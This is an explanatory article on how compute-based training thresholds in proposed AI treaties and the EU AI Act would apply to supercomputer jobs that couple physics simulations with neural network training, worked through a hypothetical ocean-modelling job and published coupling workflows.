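# Counting AI training inside coupled simulation and machine-learning jobs

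## Supercomputer jobs, neural network training and compute thresholds

A coupled job is a unit of work on a supercomputer in which a physics simulation and a neural network run at the same time and exchange data. For example, an oceanographer might ask a computing centre for 256 graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel) for 24 hours. On 224 of the GPUs, a program would calculate the currents, temperature and salt content of a stretch of the Atlantic. Every few seconds it would send its latest results to the other 32, where a second program would use them to train a neural network that could later replace the slowest part of the ocean calculation. Most of the results would never be saved to disk. The job would produce both a simulation and a trained network, but the centre would record it as a single entry of 256 GPUs for 24 hours.

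The job is a made-up example with round numbers, but research groups run many like it. Recent AI policy proposals make that single entry awkward. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have proposed a series of international agreements to restrict the training of powerful AI systems. Most of them set a threshold, measured in arithmetic operations, above which a developer needs permission to train or may not train at all. The drafters mostly had large language models in mind, the systems behind chatbots, but the oceanographer also trained a neural network. Anyone who wants to apply such a rule to a supercomputer therefore has to decide how much of the 256 chips and 24 hours went to training, and how many operations that training used.

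### Jobs, simulations and networks

At a computing centre, a job is one request for computing time. The scheduler, the software that divides the machine among its users, holds the request in a queue and then runs it as a unit. A job may contain several programs, and each launch of a program inside it is a job step. The ocean job has two steps, so a scheduler that keeps accounts by step will record the 224 chips and the 32 chips separately. If the oceanographer had built the training into the simulation program itself, the log would show one step and no record of the network.

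A research project rarely finishes in one day of computing. Scientists usually run a campaign, a set of jobs spread over weeks or months and aimed at one result, in which each job starts from the state the previous one saved. They might train the same ocean network over thirty daily jobs.

The simulation code solves the equations of the physical system. It divides the ocean into a grid of cells and time into short intervals called time steps. At each step, it calculates the new state of every cell from the old state of that cell and its neighbours. With a time step of ten minutes, one simulated year takes 52,560 steps.

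A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which multiply the network's inputs. A forward pass runs one example, such as the state of a patch of ocean, through the chain to produce a prediction, such as the patch's state an hour later. A backward pass then goes through the chain in reverse to calculate, for each weight, how the error in the prediction would change if that weight changed slightly. The program uses these results, usually averaged over a batch of examples, to adjust all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This adjustment is a parameter update, and training is a long series of them. Inference is the use of a trained network to make predictions, which requires only forward passes and leaves the weights unchanged.

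A surrogate is a network that approximates all or part of a slower simulation. The ocean network will be a surrogate once it is trained. The 32 chips that update its weights during the job make up the learning component.

Simulation and neural network training are hard to tell apart on the chips, since both consist largely of multiplications and additions on big arrays of numbers. The simulation uses the results to update the state of the simulated ocean, while the training program uses them to update the network's weights.

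### Operations and precision

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that the computer stores in a binary form of scientific notation. FLOP is a quantity, like kilometres driven, while FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, is a speed. The training compute of a model is the number of FLOP used to train it.

Computers can store each number in more or fewer bits. Sixty-four bits (FP64) hold about sixteen significant decimal digits, 32 bits about seven, and 16 bits (FP16, or half precision) about three. Ocean and climate codes have traditionally used 64 bits, because small rounding errors can accumulate over many thousands of time steps. Neural networks can be trained with much less precise numbers, and chip makers have designed their products accordingly. Nvidia's H100, a GPU that drafters often use as a unit of measurement, does up to 989 trillion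 operations a second in FP16 and far fewer in FP64. A raw count of operations therefore depends on the format, and rule-makers disagree on whether to convert between formats before counting.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out the two usual methods. One works from the hardware:

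C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, which is the share of that peak that the chips achieve on average. Suppose the ocean job ran on H100s, and take the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumed in its own worked examples. For the 32 training chips the sum is

32 × 86,400 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP,

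or 1.4 followed by 21 places. An officer who put all 256 chips into the formula would get 1.1 × 10^22, eight times as much, and most of it would be oceanography. The larger figure would be wrong for a second reason too: the ocean code does its arithmetic in 64 bits and cannot come near the FP16 peak.

The other method uses the network's architecture. It multiplies the number of full passes, each a forward and a backward pass together, by the number of operations in one full pass. If the ocean network has 10 million weights and the program applies each weight once at every point of a 100 by 100 tile, a forward pass over the tile takes 10^7 × 10^4 × 2, or 2 × 10^11 operations, because each use of a weight takes one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, so a full pass takes about 6 × 10^11. If the program makes 500 million full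 passes in the day, the total is about 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

For large language models, this reasoning simplifies to C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The six is the sum of the same two forward and four backward operations. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22. The formula does not work for the ocean network, because that network uses each weight ten thousand times per tile. If a treaty applied the formula with D as the number of tiles, the result would be 3 × 10^16, which is too low by a factor of ten thousand.

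The hardware and architecture estimates for the same 32 chips differ by a factor of four to five, although the arithmetic in both is correct. If the network needed 3 × 10^20 operations, the chips ran at about 11% of their peak rather than the assumed 50%. That is quite possible in a coupled job, because the training chips sit idle while they wait for the simulation's next batch of results. A company that trains a language model on text prepared in advance has no such wait. The Commission allows companies an error margin of 30%, and an estimate for a coupled job could fall far outside it if it uses a utilisation figure from language models.

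### Why the proposals count operations

Training compute is a proxy for dangerous capability, which the drafters want to limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer to set limits by what a trained system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training. The number of training operations can at least be estimated in advance.

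Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals since 2023 and found two main arguments for basing thresholds on compute. First, models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws, so a threshold can serve as a first filter for models that need a closer look. Second, compute comes from physical chips that a handful of firms make, so governments can find, withhold and count them. The Commission adds that training compute combines the size of the network and the amount of training data into one number that a developer can calculate fairly easily.

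The same proposals acknowledge that a fixed compute threshold doesn't account for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold every year. At that pace, a threshold of 10^22 FLOP would have to drop to about 10^21 after two years to catch the same capability, and one day of the ocean job would then cross it, based on the hardware estimate. They propose restricting research into better algorithms as well, and letting a technical body revise the thresholds. Other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would have states meet once a year to revise the threshold, and the policy researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler would revise it every couple of months.

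Some critics want thresholds that also consider the number of parameters, the quality of the data or the model's tested abilities, because scaling laws only summarise what researchers have observed so far and may not continue to hold. Each of these measures has problems. For example, there is no standard measure of data quality, and abilities are hard to predict before training. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the first, large round of training or also the later refinement and the compute used to run the finished model.

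For scientific computing, false alarms are the more serious problem. The link between compute and general ability comes from models trained on broad collections of text and images. A network trained only on Atlantic temperature and salinity data will not learn to write computer viruses, however long the job lasts. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and also considers whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. It gives the example of a model trained on weather patterns or physical systems with 10^24 FLOP, ten times its threshold, which it does not class as general-purpose AI. A treaty that relied only on operation counts would include that model in the category.

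### The thresholds on the table

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for governing AI by controlling its hardware. Four focus on verification methods and leave the thresholds open. The other four, all from 2025, give figures: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. Some of these also limit a machine's speed, regardless of what it runs.

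| Proposal | Training needs monitoring or a licence above | Training banned above | Machine needs monitoring or a licence above | Machine banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of an existing model) | 16 H100-equivalents | no figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no figure | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |
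| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |

The two lowest thresholds in the table, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP, differ by a factor of a thousand, and for the ocean job this gap matters more than any refinement of the counting. At 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP a day, the 32 training chips would need about a week to reach the first and about twenty years to reach the second. Limits on computing speed would apply sooner. At FP16 speed, the job's 256 chips total about 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is above the level at which Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for the machine, though no network trained on it would come near their limit on training.

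Earlier proposals differed at least as much. Scholefield and colleagues list thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP from four sources. Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed the lowest in 2023, so Miotti's lower threshold rose ten-thousandfold in under two years. These thresholds are judgements about risk made while models were growing fast, and negotiators should expect them to change again.

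### Training runs and chip clusters in the MIRI draft

Only the draft by Scher and colleagues, a full treaty text with a commentary, sets its threshold low enough that ordinary science could reach it. The four drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns of human extinction from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to apply the rules.

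Their text defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", whether by gradients or by some other search or learning method. The definition covers pre-training (the first large round of training), fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and several other kinds of training. It has no exception for scientific purposes, and it does not require a training run to be a separate job. Under this definition, the 32 chips in the ocean job perform a training run from the first parameter update to the last.

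Any doubt is about whether the network counts as an "AI". The draft's definition covers computational systems that perform tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, and the drafters concede that it may be too broad. They want a later version to exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers and image recognition. An ocean surrogate seems to belong with these, but until the definition is narrowed, a cautious computing centre would have to treat the network as an AI.

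Three thresholds then apply:

- Above the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP, the state must report the run before it starts and supply all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and the run may use only techniques from an approved list.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, the draft bans post-training, which means further training of a model after its pre-training. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement also falls under this limit, so a group that went on training an old weather network would face the lower ceiling.
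- Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft bans training altogether.

The technical body may exempt activities it considers safe, and the draft names self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples. The draft does not name climate or physics models, but its wording could cover them.

The duty to supply all the training data beforehand is hard to apply to a coupled job, because the data do not exist when the oceanographer submits the job and most of them will last only minutes. An inspector could instead receive the simulation code and its starting conditions and, in principle, regenerate the data, but the draft does not provide for that.

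The drafters explain the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 by noting that 16 H100s would take around a week to reach it, so hobbyists would not cross it by accident. That assumes the chips run at full peak speed; at 50% utilisation they need two weeks. Suppose an ocean campaign runs thirty daily jobs that train one network, and these count as a single process. By the hardware estimate, the campaign crosses the threshold on the eighth day, but by the architecture estimate it has reached only 9 × 10^21 after the thirtieth. The draft's definition does not make clear whether the thirty jobs are one process.

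A separate rule applies to covered chip clusters, meaning any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, provided that the chips are in one place, have fast links between them or work together over a network. The drafters' examples include three eight-GPU servers in one building and "every supercomputer". States would have to keep all such clusters in declared facilities, open to inspection and subject to monitoring. The oceanographer's machine would therefore be supervised even when nobody was training anything on it, and the training thresholds would determine only which runs need approval.

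Some supercomputers have only general-purpose processors and no GPUs. Whether those processors count as "AI chips" depends on a clause in the definition about hardware that owners could effectively repurpose. States would also have to try to keep AI chips apart from other computer hardware in the declared facilities, but many research supercomputers have both kinds in the same hall because their users need both.

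### What is law

No state had adopted any of these treaty texts by December 2026, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty is missing. But the European Union's AI Act is law. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities when its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer then has extra duties, including evaluating the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft and attack. The Commission can change the figure without a new Act.

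The lower European figure, 10^23 FLOP, has weaker standing because it comes from European Commission guidelines that do not bind companies. Above roughly that amount of training compute, the Commission regards a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose. A model's actual abilities can still place it inside or outside that category, whatever its compute.

In July 2026 an amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* notes that it did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models. Those rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Act takes full effect in August 2028, according to the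 timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

None of this applies to the ocean job. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development that are not yet on the market, and a surrogate for ocean physics would fail the Commission's test of generality even if it were sold.

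## Deciding whether a job contains training

Staff at a computing centre don't have time to examine the architecture of every network in every job. Many jobs used hardware too small to reach the threshold whatever they ran, so an officer can rule them out with one multiplication and examine only the rest.

### The capacity ceiling

If the officer sets the utilisation at 100%, the hardware formula gives an upper limit on the job's training operations, because no real job trains a network at peak speed from start to finish. If that limit is below a threshold, the job alone cannot have crossed the threshold, and the officer doesn't need to know what it ran. The calculation needs only the number of chips, their type and the length of the job, which the scheduler already records.

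An H100 performs at most 989 × 10^12 half-precision operations a second. At that rate, sixteen chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about 632,000 seconds (10^22 ÷ (16 × 989 × 10^12)), which is the week or so that the MIRI drafters had in mind, while two thousand chips reach it in 84 minutes.

| H100s at peak speed | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 20 years |
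| 256 | 11 hours | 46 days | 15 months |
| 2,000 | 84 minutes | 140 hours | 59 days |

The same test is quicker to apply in chip-hours. It takes about 2,800 H100-hours to reach 10^22 FLOP, 281,000 to reach 10^24 and 2.8 million to reach 10^25. If a centre limits jobs to 24 hours, a single job needs about 117 H100s to reach 10^22 FLOP and nearly 12,000 to reach 10^24. Small jobs, such as four GPUs over a weekend or a hundred for a day, therefore fall below 10^22, and almost any single job on a research machine falls below 10^24.

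The ocean job uses 256 chips for 24 hours, or 6,144 H100-hours, which gives a ceiling of 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is above the 10^22 threshold, so the ceiling does not rule the job out. The ceiling for the 32 training chips is 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but the officer can use that figure only after establishing that no training happened on the other 224 chips.

The test does not clear a campaign of jobs either. A threshold applies to a training run, which can continue from one job to the next, so the officer has to add up all the jobs that worked on the same network. Thirty daily ocean jobs have a ceiling of 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP on the training chips alone, and whole research projects are far larger. The U.S. Department of Energy's *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 75 high-impact projects* (2025) announced the 2026 awards from the programme that distributes 60%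 of the time on the department's largest machines at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories. Awards are in node-hours, a node being one of the many linked computers in a machine. One award, whose one-line description does not mention training, gives 1,228,800 node-hours to a study of a protein on the surface of HIV. Even if each node were only as fast as one H100, which understates the speed of nodes that hold several GPUs, that project would have a ceiling of 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, above the level at which the MIRI draft bans training.

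A real training run falls well short of the ceiling. In *Learning to Scale the Summit*, Joubert, Messer and colleagues surveyed the use of AI on Summit, an Oak Ridge machine that was the world's fastest when it opened in 2018. Its ceiling was just over 3 × 10^18 operations a second in mixed 16-bit and 32-bit precision, enough to perform 10^22 FLOP in under an hour. The fastest training job in the survey, which reconstructed electron densities from microscope images, peaked at 2.15 × 10^18 and would have needed 78 minutes at that speed. Another team trained a language-model architecture on chemical compounds written as text. That job peaked at 6 × 10^17, a fifth of Summit's maximum, and would have needed over four and a half hours.

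The officer has to use the peak speed of the chips in that machine and know how the agreement counts operations at different precisions. Recent chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, so the ceiling on the job's operations roughly doubles if the agreement counts operations without adjusting for precision.

A job that fails the test may still contain no training. *AI-coupled HPC Workflows* (Jha, Pascuzzi and Turilli, 2022) describes a simulation of atoms that ran on 4,560 Summit nodes and used a neural network instead of the slow quantum-mechanical calculation of the forces. It reached 275 × 10^15 operations a second in its fastest mode. A day at that speed would take 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, none of it for training, because the network was already trained.

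### Three questions for each component

For each remaining job, the officer lists the simulation code, any networks inside it, the training program, and the programs that analyse results or choose what to simulate next. The officer then asks the same three questions about each component.

A component is a learning component if any network parameters change while it runs. Otherwise it only makes predictions, regardless of the network's size or how many GPUs it occupies. A scientific job can therefore contain a full-sized language model and train nothing. For example, *RHAPSODY* (Alsaadi, Hooten and colleagues, 2025) describes a biology project that uses language models to read large collections of papers and propose mechanisms, which is entirely inference.

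Training on simulated temperatures and currents suggests a narrow surrogate, while training on text suggests a model that may be relevant to a treaty on general AI. Science projects are not always limited to narrow models. The Department of Energy's examples for 2026 include designing proteins from prompts in ordinary language. A network that responds to such prompts must have learned from text at some stage, though perhaps in someone else's training run.

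Deleting the changed parameters does not remove a component from the count, because the MIRI draft's definition of a training run applies even if the user deletes the result. Saved parameters still matter because the run can continue from them in another job and an inspector can examine them. Checking which parameters were kept also distinguishes one long training run from a search that trains many networks and discards most of them. Joubert and colleagues list a team that used 4,200 Summit nodes to search for the best network for finding defects in microscope images, at 152.5 × 10^15 operations a second. A day at that rate would pass 10^22 FLOP in total, but each candidate network would account for only part of it. The MIRI draft does not settle whether such a search is one training run or many.

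The answers are easy for the ocean job. Only the training program changes parameters. It uses data that the simulation produces in the same job, and the oceanographer saves the weights at the end.

Some learned models are not neural networks. On Summit, Joubert and colleagues found decision trees, support vector machines and several kinds of regression as well as the more common neural networks. The draft's wording about "an AI's parameters" could also cover these other models, but they rarely need enough computing to matter.

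### Coupling patterns and their answers

Two classifications, both designed to help explain performance, describe how scientists connect simulations and neural networks. Neither sorts jobs by whether they train anything, but both can help identify where to look for training.

The more detailed classification is by Brewer, Gainaru and colleagues (2024), in *AI-coupled HPC Workflow Applications, Middleware and Performance*. (HPC, or high-performance computing, usually means work on supercomputers.) They reviewed large published workflows and identified six "execution motifs", recurring patterns in how data and control pass between simulation and AI. They describe the list as incomplete and still changing. The table applies the three questions to each motif.

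| Motif | Example | Do parameters change during the work? | On what data? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | A model watches many protein simulations, stops the unproductive ones and starts others | Usually not; the team trains the model beforehand | Earlier or synthetic results | Nothing new to keep |
| Multistage pipeline | Networks filter drug candidates between stages of simulation | Not for the filtering itself | None | Nothing new to keep |
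| Inverse design | A network works back from a material's behaviour to the properties that cause it | Often, as new simulations finish | Simulated materials | Yes, for the next round |
| Digital replica | A model of a fusion reactor runs alongside the real one | From time to time, when its predictions drift from the measurements | Instrument readings and simulations | Yes, the updated replica stays in use |
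| Distributed models | Networks near an instrument compress or analyse data for a simulation elsewhere | Sometimes, possibly at another site | Instrument readings and simulations | Yes, where an update happens |
| Adaptive training | A fusion simulation produces data to train its own surrogate, and the algorithm requests more where coverage is thin | Yes, throughout | Simulation output | Yes, the network is the product |

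The ocean job belongs in the last row. Workflows without physics belong there too, because Brewer and colleagues put searches for better network designs and the adaptive training of large language models under the same motif.

The motif cannot reliably be identified from the software's name. Brewer and colleagues present DeepDriveMD, a framework for directing protein simulations, as a typical case of steering, in which the training comes first. They also describe a campaign that used DeepDriveMD for steering alongside a network that learned which regions the simulations had already covered. Alsaadi and colleagues mention a related framework, DeepDriveSim, in which the surrogate can be refined while the simulations run. An officer who saw either name in a log would still have to ask which motif the job used.

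Jha and colleagues use a simpler classification, based on where the model sits relative to the simulation. In "ML-in-HPC", a model replaces part or all of a simulation. One example is the atomic simulation on Summit. Another is the ATLAS experiment at the CERN particle physics laboratory, where learned models replace parts of the slow detector simulation. In "ML-about-HPC", the model runs beside the simulations and exchanges results with them. In "ML-out-HPC", the model is outside the simulations and directs the campaign.

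Where a model sits relative to the simulation is a weak guide to whether a job includes training. Colmena, a framework that Jha and colleagues place in the "about" group, searched 100,000 molecules for good battery electrolytes and retrained its models as simulations finished. The same group includes MuMMI, a cancer-research system whose models choose which coarse simulations of a protein to rerun in full atomic detail. That choice can be made without updating the models' parameters. The "out" group includes EXARL, which trains a network by trial and error to pick temperatures for simulated polymers. It also includes a project that trained many networks on cancer data to find an efficient network design and ran no simulation.

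### How many projects mix the two

Recent figures are scarce. The Department of Energy received 143 proposals for 2026 and chose 75. Several of the ten projects it highlighted involve machine learning, including ensembles of extreme weather and predictions of plasma in fusion reactors. The announcement does not give the number of projects that use AI or the number that train a network during a simulation.

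The best count is several years old. Joubert and colleagues read the proposals for 662 project-years of work on Summit between 2018 and 2022 (a project that ran for two years counts twice). A third of the projects were actively using AI or machine learning, and another 8% had an indirect connection, such as planned use. In INCITE, the active share rose from 20% in 2019 to about 31%. A further 28% were planning or exploring its use, had used it in the past, or used it indirectly.

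For a treaty, these figures overstate the problem in one way, because they include projects with no simulation and projects that only ran a finished network. In the main allocation programmes, the most common use of machine learning was submodels inside simulation codes. Together with classification, analysis of results, surrogates and learned forces between atoms, these submodels made up more than three-quarters of the use. Loops in which simulation and learning feed each other were in the remainder, although the survey predicted that they would grow. The figures are also shares of projects, not of computing. The survey left out the compute spent on machine learning, partly because a method that saves much simulation time may need very little computing itself.

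Computing centres themselves may not know whether a job contains training. In a chapter of *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report from a National Science Foundation workshop, the organisations that run American research machines write that one Pittsburgh machine supported 1,360 projects in 103 fields in about a year. They add that it would be useful to understand whether resources had gone to training AI models.

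### Why one label per job is not enough

Computing centres tend to give each project a single label. Joubert and colleagues gave each Summit project the one category that seemed most prominent. *Aurora* (2025), a technical description of Argonne's Aurora supercomputer, lists each of the machine's first projects under a "pillar" such as Simulation or Learning. The pillars are a rough guide at best to the software a project uses. One Simulation project uses RXMD-NN, a code that calculates the forces between atoms with a neural network, while a Learning project relies on BerkeleyGW, a conventional physics code for the behaviour of electrons.

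A treaty could work the same way. The user would declare each job to be either simulation or training, and the centre would count every operation in a training job and none in a simulation job. This would take little effort and be easy to audit. The count would be correct only if each job has a single purpose, each training run stays inside its own jobs, and each operation belongs either to the physics or to the learning.

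Jobs that use adaptive training don't fit the assumption that a job has a single purpose. In the fusion workflow from the table, the simulation runs, the surrogate trains on the output, and the algorithm decides what to simulate next. Labeling the whole job "simulation" leaves out the training, while labeling it "training" counts all the physics as training. For the ocean job, the two labels give a training count of either zero or eight times the hardware estimate for the training chips. Larger campaigns are even more mixed. Jha and colleagues describe IMPECCABLE, a search for COVID-19 drugs that used all three of their modes in one loop.

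Training a digital replica does not always happen in a separate job. Scientists train the replica before the work begins, then occasionally update it inside jobs whose main purpose is to monitor a reactor or run a simulation. A centre that labelled jobs by main purpose would miss all of these updates.

Work can also spread across institutions, as Brewer and colleagues' distributed motif allows. Joubert and colleagues describe a project on how the coronavirus copies itself that ran atom-level simulations on one machine in California and another at Argonne. It trained a neural network either on up to 256 nodes of Summit in Tennessee or on a specialised AI computer at Argonne. No centre could have seen the whole campaign in its own logs.

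The assumption that each operation belongs to either simulation or training fails in differentiable simulators, where the gradients that update the network pass backwards through the physics code. The same multiplication is then part of both the physics calculation and the backward pass. Neither classification has a category for this. Alsaadi and colleagues come closest when they mention training embedded in simulations of fluid flow. EXARL presents a milder version of the problem, since each polymer simulation is run only to score the network's last choice of temperature.

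"Simulation" is an accurate label when no component of a job changes a model's parameters, which was probably true of most projects on Summit. The effect of labelling mixed jobs as training depends on the reporting threshold. At 10^25 FLOP, a centre could label every mixed job as training, overcount by a factor of eight, and still find that hardly any scientific campaign came near the limit. At 10^22 FLOP, the same shortcut would make the ocean job reportable on its first day.

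### Many tasks inside one allocation

Newer software makes a single label per job even less reliable. A scheduler gives each job a set of nodes, called an allocation, for a fixed time. Inside the allocation, the user can start a runtime system, a program that divides the nodes among many smaller tasks. The centre's scheduler may have no record of these tasks.

RHAPSODY, which Alsaadi and colleagues presented in December 2025, is a runtime system for mixtures of simulation and AI. The user describes each task and the processors it needs, states which tasks depend on which, and sets general preferences. RHAPSODY tracks free processors, matches tasks to them and passes each task to a lower-level program that launches it. It keeps more tasks ready than the nodes can run, so that when one ends another starts immediately. A task can be a large parallel simulation, a small analysis function, a long-running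 service such as a language model that answers requests, or a simulation and a neural network that constantly exchange data.

The RHAPSODY paper describes an experiment that ran 295 tasks on Frontier, Summit's successor at Oak Ridge, to see how many different types could overlap. Up to 11 types ran at once on 256 nodes and about 22 on 1,024 nodes. Two tasks counted as different types if they differed in whether they were parallel, whether they used a GPU, or how many processes they used, regardless of their purpose. The tasks were dummy simulations, and none of the paper's six experiments trained a network. RHAPSODY can work with training software, so the experiments show that one allocation can hold a very mixed job, but they don't measure how much training such a job would contain.

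In the same paper's test of language models answering batches of requests, the GPUs were 90 to 95% busy, and all of that work was inference. Long stretches of heavy GPU use therefore give inspectors poor evidence of training.

Some of these jobs have no fixed contents when the user submits them. Alsaadi and colleagues describe a protein-design workflow called IMPRESS, in which an AI planning agent selects the next simulation, analysis or learning task based on earlier results. A rule that requires the training run to be declared in advance, as the MIRI draft does, would have to accept an upper limit on training for such a job, because nobody knows when the job is submitted how much training the agent will choose to do.

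### Labelling steps or separating jobs

Drafters who want to keep labels can apply them to individual job steps instead of whole jobs. This is enough for the ocean job and takes almost no extra effort, because the two programs start separately. It fails when a scientist has built the training into the simulation program.

It also fails where a runtime system starts the tasks. RHAPSODY follows each task from launch to completion, so records could exist, but the user runs the software that keeps them, and somebody would have to add a field for each task's purpose. A GPU may simulate for ten minutes and train for the next five, so the label would have to apply to a period of use rather than to the whole GPU. A centre could instead require all training tasks to stay on a fixed group of nodes, which RHAPSODY would allow because it can partition an allocation. The capacity ceiling would then apply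 only to that group. Some hardware would sit idle, because simulations could no longer use the training nodes between training tasks.

The stricter option is to require training to run in a separate job. The centre could then identify the training from the scheduler's records, without relying on the user's software. Separating the jobs would have several drawbacks for scientists.

Separate jobs would have to pass the data through storage. Alsaadi and colleagues compared passing data from simulation tasks to AI tasks through shared memory and through files on a RAM disk (memory that behaves like a disk). Shared memory was faster at every scale and cut the running time by up to half. The tasks were stand-ins that did little except move data, so a real simulation would lose a smaller share of its time by using files. But separate jobs would usually have to use the centre's shared storage, which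 is slower than a RAM disk.

Joubert and colleagues estimated that training a standard image-recognition network across the whole Summit supercomputer would require reading 20 terabytes a second, while the shared file system could deliver 2.5. The drives inside the nodes could deliver over 27, but they did not keep their contents between jobs. Each new training job therefore had to begin by copying over its data, which could be hundreds of terabytes.

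Separate jobs also have to queue separately. A simulation that needs an updated network every few minutes cannot wait for the scheduler to start a training job, so the rule would forbid this kind of science or force it into a slower form. Centres are already under pressure to move away from separate batch jobs. In *OLCF’s Advanced Computing Ecosystem (ACE)*, a report on the 2025 fiscal year, Oak Ridge's computing facility describes how the spread of AI and the fast output of scientific instruments strain the traditional batch system.

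Users could easily satisfy a rule about separate jobs without revealing much. Each day of the ocean network's training would be a job of 768 H100-hours, far below the 2,800 that 10^22 FLOP requires, and the officer would clear all thirty jobs one at a time. To add them together, the centre would have to record which network each job started from and which it saved. Neither small labels nor separate jobs help with a differentiable simulator, because its physics and training share the same operations.

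## Trained networks running inside simulation codes

A frozen network is a trained network whose parameters do not change while it runs. It adds nothing to a job's training compute, however often the simulation calls it, but it can take up most of the job's running time. The Summit survey suggests that officers will see this case often.

### One time step with a network in it

A climate model cannot calculate everything that happens inside a grid cell tens of kilometres wide. Its programmers therefore add parameterisations, which are simplified formulas that estimate the effect of small processes from the cell's average state. Many groups now replace one of these formulas with a trained network.

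Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, did this for cloud physics in the climate model ICON, using grid cells 80 km wide. At each time step, the coupled code does the following:

1. The solver, the part that advances the equations, updates the air in every cell.
2. For each cell, it gives the network eight numbers: pressure, temperature and the amounts of vapour, cloud water, cloud ice, rain, snow and graupel (soft hail).
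3. The network makes a forward pass. It first estimates whether any cloud process is active. In 81% of cells none is, and the output is zero. In the others, it returns seven rates of change, one for temperature and one for each form of water.
4. The code corrects any rate that would leave the cell with less than no rain or ice.
5. The solver multiplies each rate by the length of the time step, adds the result to the old value and moves on.

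Nothing in this sequence compares the network's output with a correct answer, so there is no error to propagate backwards, and the 340,248 weights stay the same from the first time step to the last.

Climate researchers call such a run "online", meaning that the network is coupled to the running model. Machine-learning engineers use "online training" for updating a network as new data arrive. The word "update" is also ambiguous. *Retrofitting Earth System Models with Cadence-Limited Neural Operator Updates* (2025) uses it for corrections to the simulated climate, not to the network's weights. An officer who searched job descriptions for either word would flag many jobs that do no training.

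### Eddies in an ocean model

In an early large example from 2021, a team working with the ocean code MOM6 used a small network to estimate the energy of ocean eddies, swirling currents that are often too small for a global model with 25 km cells to represent. Modellers usually estimate this energy with an extra equation that contains tuned terms. The team trained the network on output from a finer simulation, with cells of about 10 km, to estimate the energy from four properties of the larger flow. They then froze the network and used it in place of the extra equation.

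The team connected the two programs with SmartSim, an open-source library from Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The ocean code sends the inputs to an in-memory database, the database runs the network, and the ocean code retrieves the result (Shao, 2024, *Combining scientific simulations and AI with SmartSim*).

The researchers ran twelve copies of the ocean simulation for ten simulated years each. Each copy used 910 processor cores, and all twelve shared 16 GPUs for the network. The code called the network eight times per simulated day at 2.7 million grid points, or about 970 billion evaluations in total. In one representative copy, the network took about two hours of the 136-hour run, or 1.5%. The error in eddy energy was about 20% lower than with the older equation, although ten years is too short to tell whether the simulated ocean climate improves. Shao gives a higher figure for learned ocean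 terms, 10 to 20% extra computation on GPUs.

### Climate models since 2025

Stability has been the main difficulty. A network that predicts well on stored data can push a running model into states absent from its training data, where its errors grow until the simulation crashes. *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model* (2024) reported a five-year run with a network in place of the small cloud simulations that the climate model E3SM-MMF normally runs inside each grid column. The run's five-year average rainfall differed from the original model's by 0.96 mm a day (root mean square).

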